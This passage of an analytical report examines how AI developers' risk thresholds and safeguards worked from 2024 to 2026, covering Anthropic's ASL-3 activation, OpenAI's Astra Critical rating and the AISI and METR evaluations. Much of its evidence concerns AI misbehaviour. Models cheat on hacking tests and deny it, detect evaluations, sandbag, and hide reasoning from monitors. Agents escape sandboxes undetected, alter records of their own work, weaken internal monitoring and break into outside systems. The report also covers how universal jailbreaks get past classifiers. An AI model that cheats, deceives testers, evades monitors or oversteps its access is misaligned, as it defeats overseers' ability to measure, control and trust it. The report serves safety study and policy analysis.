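A leaked test also gives a false result, because the model already has the answers or finds them during the test. OpenAI's long-horizon model tried to find them by looking for other systems' private solutions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five frontier models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI found the cheating with an automated monitor, which may have missed some, so it treats its counts as lower bounds.

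If testers count a cheating attempt as a success, they overstate the skill they meant to measure, but if they discard it, they may underrate a model that would be just as resourceful in a real attack. One of AISI's tests was impossible to solve because of a setup error, and the model persisted until it acted outside the institute's systems and set off a security alert, though it did no damage. Testers could learn a good deal about the model's persistence from that attempt, but almost nothing about its hacking skill.

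Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, for example by giving the answers they think the testers want. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether someone was evaluating it, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技.

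A model that often suspects it is being tested may still be bad at telling tests from real work. Testers therefore also need to know how often it suspects a test when there isn't one. If Mythos had the same suspicion in 96% of its ordinary work, the suspicion wouldn't help it distinguish the two. If the rate were only 5%, its good behaviour in tests would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real work.

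A model could also do badly on purpose. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models could do this when told to, but had seen no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. Even a small chance of it matters for thresholds. Suppose again that a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and that harmless models always score low. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of hiding its ability, a low score lowers the probability of danger from 50% to about 5%. If the chance is 30%, the probability falls only to about 23%. Nobody knows the true chance for current models.

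Short tests can also miss unwanted actions by models that work alone for hours or days. If an unwanted action had a constant chance of one in 1,000 at each step, it would occur at least once in only 2% of 20-step tests but in 86% of 2,000-step jobs. Testers can solve this by running more tests, since 1,000 short ones contain 20,000 steps and should produce about 20 unwanted actions. But more short tests don't help if the behaviour appears only late in a long job, which is why OpenAI's deployment tests missed the persistence of its long-horizon model.

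### Whether people can still read a model's reasoning

The best check on several of these problems has been the model's chain of thought. A model that recognises a test, or intends to fail it, may write that in its reasoning. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI reviewer to read the model's reasoning. This helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and also revealed many cases of cheating (*Progress Report*, 2025). OpenAI has found that monitoring a model's reasoning works far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

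AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, the institute warned in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that monitorability could deteriorate. On December 2, it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some have weakened faster than the researchers expected.

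Models have changed most in what they can do without writing anything down. Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. The hardest that earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave explicit instructions in these tests and published no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

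The institute also told models to try to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 notes that this figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up at most about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions, and the newest model AISI tested succeeded without an alert less often, at 32%.

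A few weeks earlier, in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and 14 colleagues had measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing, as do models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can give a model more control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

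The November result is less reassuring than what OpenAI reported in March. OpenAI then called the models' poor control over their reasoning good news, and found that this control fell quickly with more post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Reinforcement learning is one of those stages, so the November result partly reverses the earlier one. It also gives Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss a second use, because if better text prediction brings more unwritten reasoning, limiting text prediction would also restrain that reasoning.

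Monitoring written reasoning still catches a lot of misbehaviour. OpenAI reported that agents running on Astra had tried to alter records of their own work and weaken the monitoring of internal jobs, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with that reasoning. AISI also thinks monitoring remains useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. A developer that relies on written reasoning to confirm a low test score should therefore expect to have less confidence in the same score next year.

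### Self-assessment and outside assessment

Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research have been as ambiguous as measurements of biological risk, but in this case an outside organisation has checked a company's answer. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than the doubling its threshold refers to. METR read the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

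METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the published "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but "less than two" understated how close the company was to its threshold and omitted the company's doubt about whether it had crossed it.

METR then made its own estimate. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed some 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

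The estimate has a wide margin of error. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

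How close these figures are to the threshold depends heavily on how the threshold is worded. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. A threshold that counted only AI's own contribution would then seem fairly distant, while one that counted the whole acceleration whenever AI was a substantial cause would seem about to be reached.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the previous Risk Report, from February. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very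 low.

Outside review has therefore corrected how confident the company sounded, which matters when a threshold depends on a close judgement. But METR depended on Anthropic for access. GovAI points out that the policy requires an independent review only if a model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic also considers its own report "significantly redacted". The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi observed that the Trust had not done so for the August report and recommended that it do so next time.

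Readers also have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could accelerate other AI developers, which is believable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help a rival. For the same reason, evidence of this danger becomes harder to publish as the danger grows.

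Other subjects have been easier to report on. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and said that no redactions beyond those it noted had been important to its conclusions. But more openness might not have settled the question of acceleration, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

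### Better tests

Developers and evaluators have improved their methods in response to some of these failures. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes testing the company's monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and auditing current internal use. A test based on a real incident involves behaviour that has already happened. It can also be harder for a model to recognise as a test, because the files and tool responses are genuine, while artificial ones can contain inconsistencies that reveal the test. But recorded incidents include only failures that somebody noticed, so OpenAI needs the audits to look for others.

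In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether anything could make the measured capabilities or the monitoring results misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence in both. This step takes few resources and is easy to copy. An outside tester can't discover by itself how a developer trained a model, so a low score is more trustworthy when the developer has answered such questions.

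After some of its agents acted against real people during a hacking test, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered the tests' design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most of its testing by October 1.

The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Restricting access makes a test less likely to hurt anyone, but the test may then understate what the model could do for that attacker. This tradeoff becomes harder to avoid as models improve, because the most realistic test of a very capable model is also the most likely to cause damage.

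### Acting when nobody can rule the danger out

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring of Astra in August 2026. Both acted before they had proof of danger because they could not rule it out. Under this rule, a developer needs to protect people from a model unless it has a good argument that the model is not dangerous.

Even a sensible version of the rule may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a safeguard costs 50 units, a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and the safeguard would certainly prevent it. The safeguard is worth having whenever the probability of danger is above 5%. If a developer acts on 20 models that each have a 5% chance of being dangerous, it should expect 19 of the alarms to be false. The 20 safeguards together cost 1,000 units, the same as the one catastrophe they should be expected to prevent. At higher probabilities, the rule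 saves more than it costs.

Precautions also burden people outside the company. A biologist whose legitimate question is blocked loses time whether or not the model is dangerous, and customers may move to a rival with less strict filters. Finding out whether an alarm was false can also take a long time. The Boston trial included Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic activated ASL-3. Its results are consistent both with AI giving beginners no help and with AI more than doubling their chances, so they don't show whether Anthropic's precaution was necessary.

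If tests stay saturated, a company that can't rule out a capability in one model probably won't be able to rule it out in the next, stronger one. The safeguards then apply to every new model, which is reasonable if they are affordable, but the threshold no longer separates one model from another. The next threshold has the same problem, and its safeguards are much more expensive, which adds to the pressure on staff that Karnofsky described.

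Which thresholds the rule covers therefore matters as much as the rule itself. Anthropic wrote privately in August that it had plausibly more than doubled the pace of research. If it had treated that threshold as it treated the one for biological weapons in 2025, that statement alone would have triggered the response.

Acting on uncertainty also makes it harder to persuade anyone else, as Anthropic found with biology. An announcement that a company "cannot rule out" a danger reveals little about how likely the company thinks it is. A company that puts the probability at 5% and one that puts it at 60% can both truthfully say this, but a government would have reason to respond to them very differently. Campos's 2023 proposal that companies publish numerical estimates of risk would help.

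## The first safeguards switched on by capability triggers, 2024 to 2025

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the model would help people with little expertise or few resources make a weapon of mass destruction. None had established that its model could. OpenAI had already raised its rating for an earlier model, o1, but its rules at the time required very little at that rating.

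### o1 and the Medium rating

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four levels of risk (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and applied them to hacking, persuasion, autonomy and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated the model Medium or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), dated December 5, rates o1 Medium for persuasion and CBRN weapons and Low for hacking and autonomy.

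OpenAI had found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered the added risk limited because such experts already know a great deal, and it thought other people would still lack the laboratory skills. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, which discusses the same Medium rating for the earlier o1-preview, objects that OpenAI was still developing a hands-on test of those skills. It adds that a High rating would have prevented immediate release, while Medium did not commit OpenAI to any special measures.

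OpenAI strengthened its safeguards anyway, to be ready before a model reached High. It removed sensitive material from the training data, trained the model to refuse more requests, and stepped up its monitoring and suspension of users. The release went ahead, so the rating served as an early warning rather than a trigger.

The Low rating for o1's autonomy was somewhat uncertain. METR tested an earlier version of the model and estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model had not used its tools correctly. OpenAI relied on iterative deployment to reveal what such tests had missed.

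### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 decision

Anthropic began preparing its ASL-3 safeguards before a model triggered them, and published an outline of its plans in October 2024. In early 2025, it judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still far enough below the threshold for helping people with basic technical training, but noticed some improvement on tests related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to apply these safeguards to its next most advanced model whether or not tests proved that the model needed them.

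Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025, though it still had not determined whether the model needed them. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests, and some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company may remove the safeguards if Opus 4 turns out to be below the threshold.

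### How the ASL-3 safeguards work

After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic assumed that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon. To get those answers from a model trained to refuse, the amateur would probably need a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the restrictions on most questions in a subject. The deployment rules are meant to make universal jailbreaks rare and short-lived. The rules don't cover misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons, or single facts that anyone can look up.

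The classifiers can block a user's message or the model's answer during the conversation. To build them, Anthropic sorted possible uses into prohibited, clearly permitted and in-between ones, generated artificial examples of each, and trained language models to tell them apart. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

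Slower, more powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards. They can't stop an answer, but they can reveal jailbreaks the live classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak and hires firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. When it learns of a jailbreak, it generates many variations and trains a new classifier on them. Organisations with a legitimate need, such as researchers, can apply for an exemption from some of the blocking.

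The other half of the package protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic put more than 100 security controls in place. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up two terabytes and the limit were ten megabytes per second, for example, copying them out would take more than two days, giving the company time to notice. Anthropic's actual limits were preliminary, and it hoped to lower them enough to gain that kind of time.

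### What the tests of ASL-3 showed

The best evidence comes from people who tried to defeat earlier versions of the classifiers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight, after an estimated 50 hours each on average. The answers they obtained were usually less detailed than an unguarded model's, though they had little reason to improve an answer once it passed.

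The classifiers that Anthropic released with Opus 4 were smaller than those in the challenge, and the company had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so they might have been easier to defeat. In automated tests, Anthropic applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 prompts, and the system blocked 99.7% of them. But this shows little about how well it would block undiscovered jailbreaks.

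Anthropic also tested whether a successful jailbreak would be useful. It gave 24 people with a scientific education but no experience in biology up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Those with the unguarded model wrote significantly better plans. Those with the jailbreak did about as well as those with only the internet, even though Anthropic gave them an extra day because of technical problems. With eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade a model's answers as much.

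Anthropic reported several weaknesses. Testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company said it could fix. Retraining on one batch of attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%, but the new classifier also blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in a set of advanced biology problems, up from 17.9%. Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available at most 10% to 20% of the time. At that rate, someone working on a weapon for 90 days could have up to 9 to 18 days of access. That might not help a person who needs constant advice, but it could help one who saves up questions. Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't confident about how likely a short period of help was to be enough.

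Anthropic's policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. The company wrote this standard and also judged whether it had met it. It interpreted the standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and conceded that others might read it more strictly.

### ChatGPT agent

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first product OpenAI classified as High for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together push a model past it.

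The biosecurity group SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. But on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models. Seven experts who tried it thought it could considerably help people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could still set a semi-experienced attacker back by months. Some of the agent's scores were probably too low, because an apparent change in the product during part of SecureBio's testing made it answer after one short burst of reasoning.

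OpenAI trained the agent to refuse help with weapons and added two automated checks to all of its traffic. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether an answer is too dangerous to show. OpenAI also uses human reviewers to find and ban offenders, and pays for reports of universal jailbreaks.

The test figures give a rough idea of how much these layers add. On difficult prompts written by experts, the model alone responded safely 87.9% of the time, leaving the other layers to catch the remaining 12.1%. The fast classifier caught 96% of biology content in a sample resembling ordinary traffic, and the slower model caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a difficult test set. If the layers failed independently, about 0.121 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838), or 2.4%, of the expert prompts would still get an unsafe answer through to the user. Someone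 who tried 50 such prompts would get about one unsafe answer on average, unless OpenAI banned them first. The real rate could be higher if the layers share weaknesses.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* observes that this was the first time OpenAI called a system safe because of its safeguards, and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. It also notes that the agent scored about as well as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability evaluations. People had therefore already spent three months using a model that had roughly similar measured ability but no High rating.

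### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on August 1, 2025. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, but that the company needed more study to decide whether it had reached the Critical Capability Level. A model reaches that level when it can significantly help someone with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties.

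The judgement was based mainly on the views of 15 experts, eight of them from the company, who worked through scenarios with the model. They estimated that the model gave substantially more help than web searches with some parts of an attack. Its answers did not consistently get past all the hardest steps, and outside testers found errors that only an expert would notice.

Google DeepMind added measures to stop dangerous answers, limited how much people could use the model, had automated systems and then people review usage, and set penalties for abusive accounts. An internal council reviewed a safety case for these measures before the launch. The company's protection of the model weights already met the standard for the Critical Capability Level. Its experts attacked the new safeguards, but it published no success rates with the model card, so outsiders could judge these safeguards less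 well than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

The same model also met an alert threshold for hacking, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had earlier. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the Critical Capability Level for hacking, and responded with safeguards and more frequent tests.

### Changes to the policies just before the activations

On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its security standard covered. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

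Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. The standard also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, but for those, Anthropic worried mainly about sabotage by the model itself. It called the change a "minor revision" and published a version with the edits marked.

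Critics replied that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered, and that criminals often break into companies by taking over employees' accounts. They also suspected that Anthropic's controls had not met the old standard. The timing makes that a fair question, but the company may have met the standard with temporary measures, and no public evidence shows whether it did. Changing a rule a week before it applies makes it less useful as a test of the company, even if the change is sensible.

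On March 31, Anthropic had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, reasoning that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. The same update added a higher threshold for weapons and described the higher threshold for AI research in more detail, so the next level was at least partly defined.

OpenAI replaced its framework in April, three months before its first High rating. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* accompanied the first launch under the new version. The new version required a High model's safeguards to be adequate for release, but no longer required them to lower its rating to Medium. It also dropped the threshold for persuasion, one of the two areas in which o1 had reached Medium. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article published the day news of Opus 4's ASL-3 status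 broke, points out that the United States had no binding rules for frontier AI. Each company could therefore change its framework on its own authority.

### What the cases have in common

| Model and date | Result | Stated certainty | Safeguards | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | Medium for CBRN weapons and persuasion | Could help experts plan; could not enable others | Filtered training data, more refusals, more monitoring | None required |
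| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Better on weapons-related tests | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | ASL-3: classifiers, jailbreak response, protection of weights | Released with ASL-3 active |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High in biology and chemistry | No "definitive evidence" | Refusal training, two-stage checks, bans | Released with safeguards active |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Reached CBRN alert threshold | More study needed on the critical level | Blocking, usage limits and review, account penalties | Released with safeguards active |

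No company confirmed that a model had crossed the threshold requiring the stronger safeguards. The tests were too ambiguous to confirm this, and experts' judgement mattered more than any single score.

The companies had also done most of the work in advance. Anthropic had published its plans seven months earlier, OpenAI had been working on biological safeguards for more than a year, and Google DeepMind already had the necessary security. None reported a long delay to a release, although outsiders might not learn of one.

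The High rating soon became normal, and with safeguards in place it did not stop OpenAI from offering a model to almost everyone. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* applied the rating to the main reasoning model, again for biology and chemistry. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* extended High ratings in both biology and hacking to models offered to ChatGPT users, including the new default models for free users.

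### Did the triggers work, or was compliance cheap?

The triggers arguably worked, because three competing companies accepted the burden of extra safeguards before anyone had proved a danger or suffered harm. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for rating its agent High without definitive evidence and calls this a model for other developers. The safeguards have also lasted. GovAI points out that Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do.

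Sceptics can answer that the companies kept their promises only where doing so did little harm to their business. The classifiers block a narrow range of content that few customers need, and the companies still put every model on sale. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had been able to apply ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

The activations are good evidence that a developer can build a safeguard in advance and switch it on under uncertainty, even though the burden of complying was light. It was light partly because the companies had prepared, which is what supporters of if-then commitments had hoped the threat of a blocked release would make them do. Karnofsky's account of how many reluctant teams Anthropic had to involve also suggests that the work was far from trivial.

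These first safeguards are much weaker evidence about what a developer will do when a safeguard requires a large sacrifice. Suppose a company is equally likely to be reliable or opportunistic. A reliable company keeps its promises 95% of the time, whatever the sacrifice, while an opportunistic one keeps them 90% of the time when the sacrifice is small but only 20% when it is large. Seeing the company keep a promise that requires little sacrifice raises the probability that it is reliable from 50% to about 51%, whereas seeing it keep one that requires a large sacrifice would raise it to about 83%.

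The next safeguards on Anthropic's original path would have been far more expensive. The highest level of security was meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, and Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND as saying this is "currently not possible". Anthropic replaced its old promises before it had to meet such a requirement, so its record in 2025 doesn't show whether it would have done so. In 2026, OpenAI's triggers began to affect models still in training, which was a harder case.

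## Triggers that reached into training in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI applied its rule on safeguards during development for the first time, to Astra. Such a rule can set a developer back more than a condition on release, because it can delay the models the developer plans to build next.

### Astra from August 7 to September 3

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks of every severity without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. On the night of August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it announced this the next day.

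OpenAI stopped any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release. An official there described this as voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

On August 18, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many jobs involving Astra were waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems. Smaller training runs and product work continued. Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

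The large run restarted on August 28, though OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experiments. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

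The release began 27 days after the first announcement, on September 3. A limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems.

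### What the delay cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only figure it gave was an estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If a company monitored half of its model use, this would add about 10% to what it spends on running models. OpenAI hasn't said what share it monitors, and it says the increase varies a lot from one job to another.

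Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the safeguards may also slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from using Astra to find and fix their own weaknesses. Blocking defenders increases risk if attackers have other tools, so the company had a safety reason as well as a commercial one to keep the restrictions narrow.

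### Separating the trigger from the Hugging Face incident

In July, a few weeks before the finding about Astra, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI gives both events as reasons for slowing down. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but on September 1 it said the two-week pause followed that incident and was meant to harden its training systems.

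The dates suggest that the incident caused the pause. On August 18, OpenAI wrote about the two weeks as if they were already over. If they were, the pause began by August 4, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, also told a security conference earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

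OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same order for the later measures. The company imposed strict controls on training and testing after the incident, then strengthened them when it seemed Astra might be Critical.

| Measure | Main cause | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI restored jobs one at a time |
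| Pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| Hold on the largest reinforcement learning run | Both | Until August 28 |
| Monitoring of all Astra use with tools, and the strictest security for Astra work | Possible Critical rating | Still in force at release |
| Limits on who can use Astra's advanced hacking abilities | Critical rating | Still in force at release |

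OpenAI might have had to limit access to Astra even without a framework of its own. Platformer's column *A big week for AI denialism*, written before the finding about Astra, says the Trump administration had already made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release.

The trigger most clearly led OpenAI to monitor all Astra use with tools and to suspend Astra jobs that didn't meet the new rules. The trigger may also have prolonged the hold on the largest run, but OpenAI hasn't said when that hold began or how long it would have lasted without the finding.

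### Whether OpenAI kept to the halt clause

OpenAI's framework says to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra. Training and tests that met the new security rules continued throughout August.

Whether this broke the clause depends partly on when the clause began to apply. Read literally, it applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI didn't say that Astra had reached that level until September 1. By then it had also judged the safeguards sufficient, so on this reading the clause never required a halt. The wording would therefore let a company avoid a halt by confirming the rating only once its safeguards were ready. Nothing suggests that OpenAI delayed the rating for this reason, and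 it tightened its controls while it was still unsure of the rating.

The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. OpenAI acted as if this requirement applied from August 7. It listed the kinds of control it was introducing that day, but on August 18 it described security requirements that it had "defined and started implementing" over the previous weeks. Some work on Astra may therefore have gone ahead before OpenAI had finished deciding what standard the work had to meet.

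The clause only requires OpenAI to "specify" a standard, which means writing it down. OpenAI went further in one respect by keeping many jobs paused until they complied. This fits the framework's broader rule that a Critical model must have sufficient safeguards during development.

It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, because the 2025 framework sets out what safeguards must achieve at the High level but leaves the Critical standard for later. OpenAI therefore wrote the Critical standard when it already knew a good deal about Astra, and then decided itself that Astra met it.

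Some of OpenAI's evidence is encouraging. In one simulated hacking test, models had a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to say that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable across settings.

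Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI reported on release day that Astra controls its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI points out that these conditions were artificial. In its simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The drop probably reflects a real improvement, but some of it could be due to monitors missing more of what Astra does.

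OpenAI thus met its own standard while one of its main ways of detecting danger was getting weaker. If the standard had required that people could monitor a new model at least as well as the last one, Astra would have failed it, and nobody knows how long the delay would have lasted.

### Whether an earlier model already qualified

Platformer asked before the finding about Astra whether the models in the July incident had themselves reached Critical. AI safety experts had pointed out that those models found and used a previously unknown flaw without anyone directing them. If they qualified, the halt clause should have applied to them in July. OpenAI didn't answer the question. (The columnist discloses being engaged to an Anthropic employee.)

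One unknown flaw doesn't satisfy the first description of Critical, which requires attacks of all severity levels on many well-protected systems. The second description fits better, since the models carried out an attack from start to finish to reach a goal. Whether the attack reached Critical would depend on how novel it was and how well protected the targets were, and OpenAI could judge both better than outsiders.

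OpenAI said on August 7 that it had evaluated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and found them to be High. That leaves some doubt about the models in the July incident, because at least one was unreleased, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and OpenAI didn't give its rating. The framework lets staff consider all available evidence when they rate a model, so a real attack could count alongside test scores, and it would be odd to give a successful break-in less weight than a laboratory benchmark.

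### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

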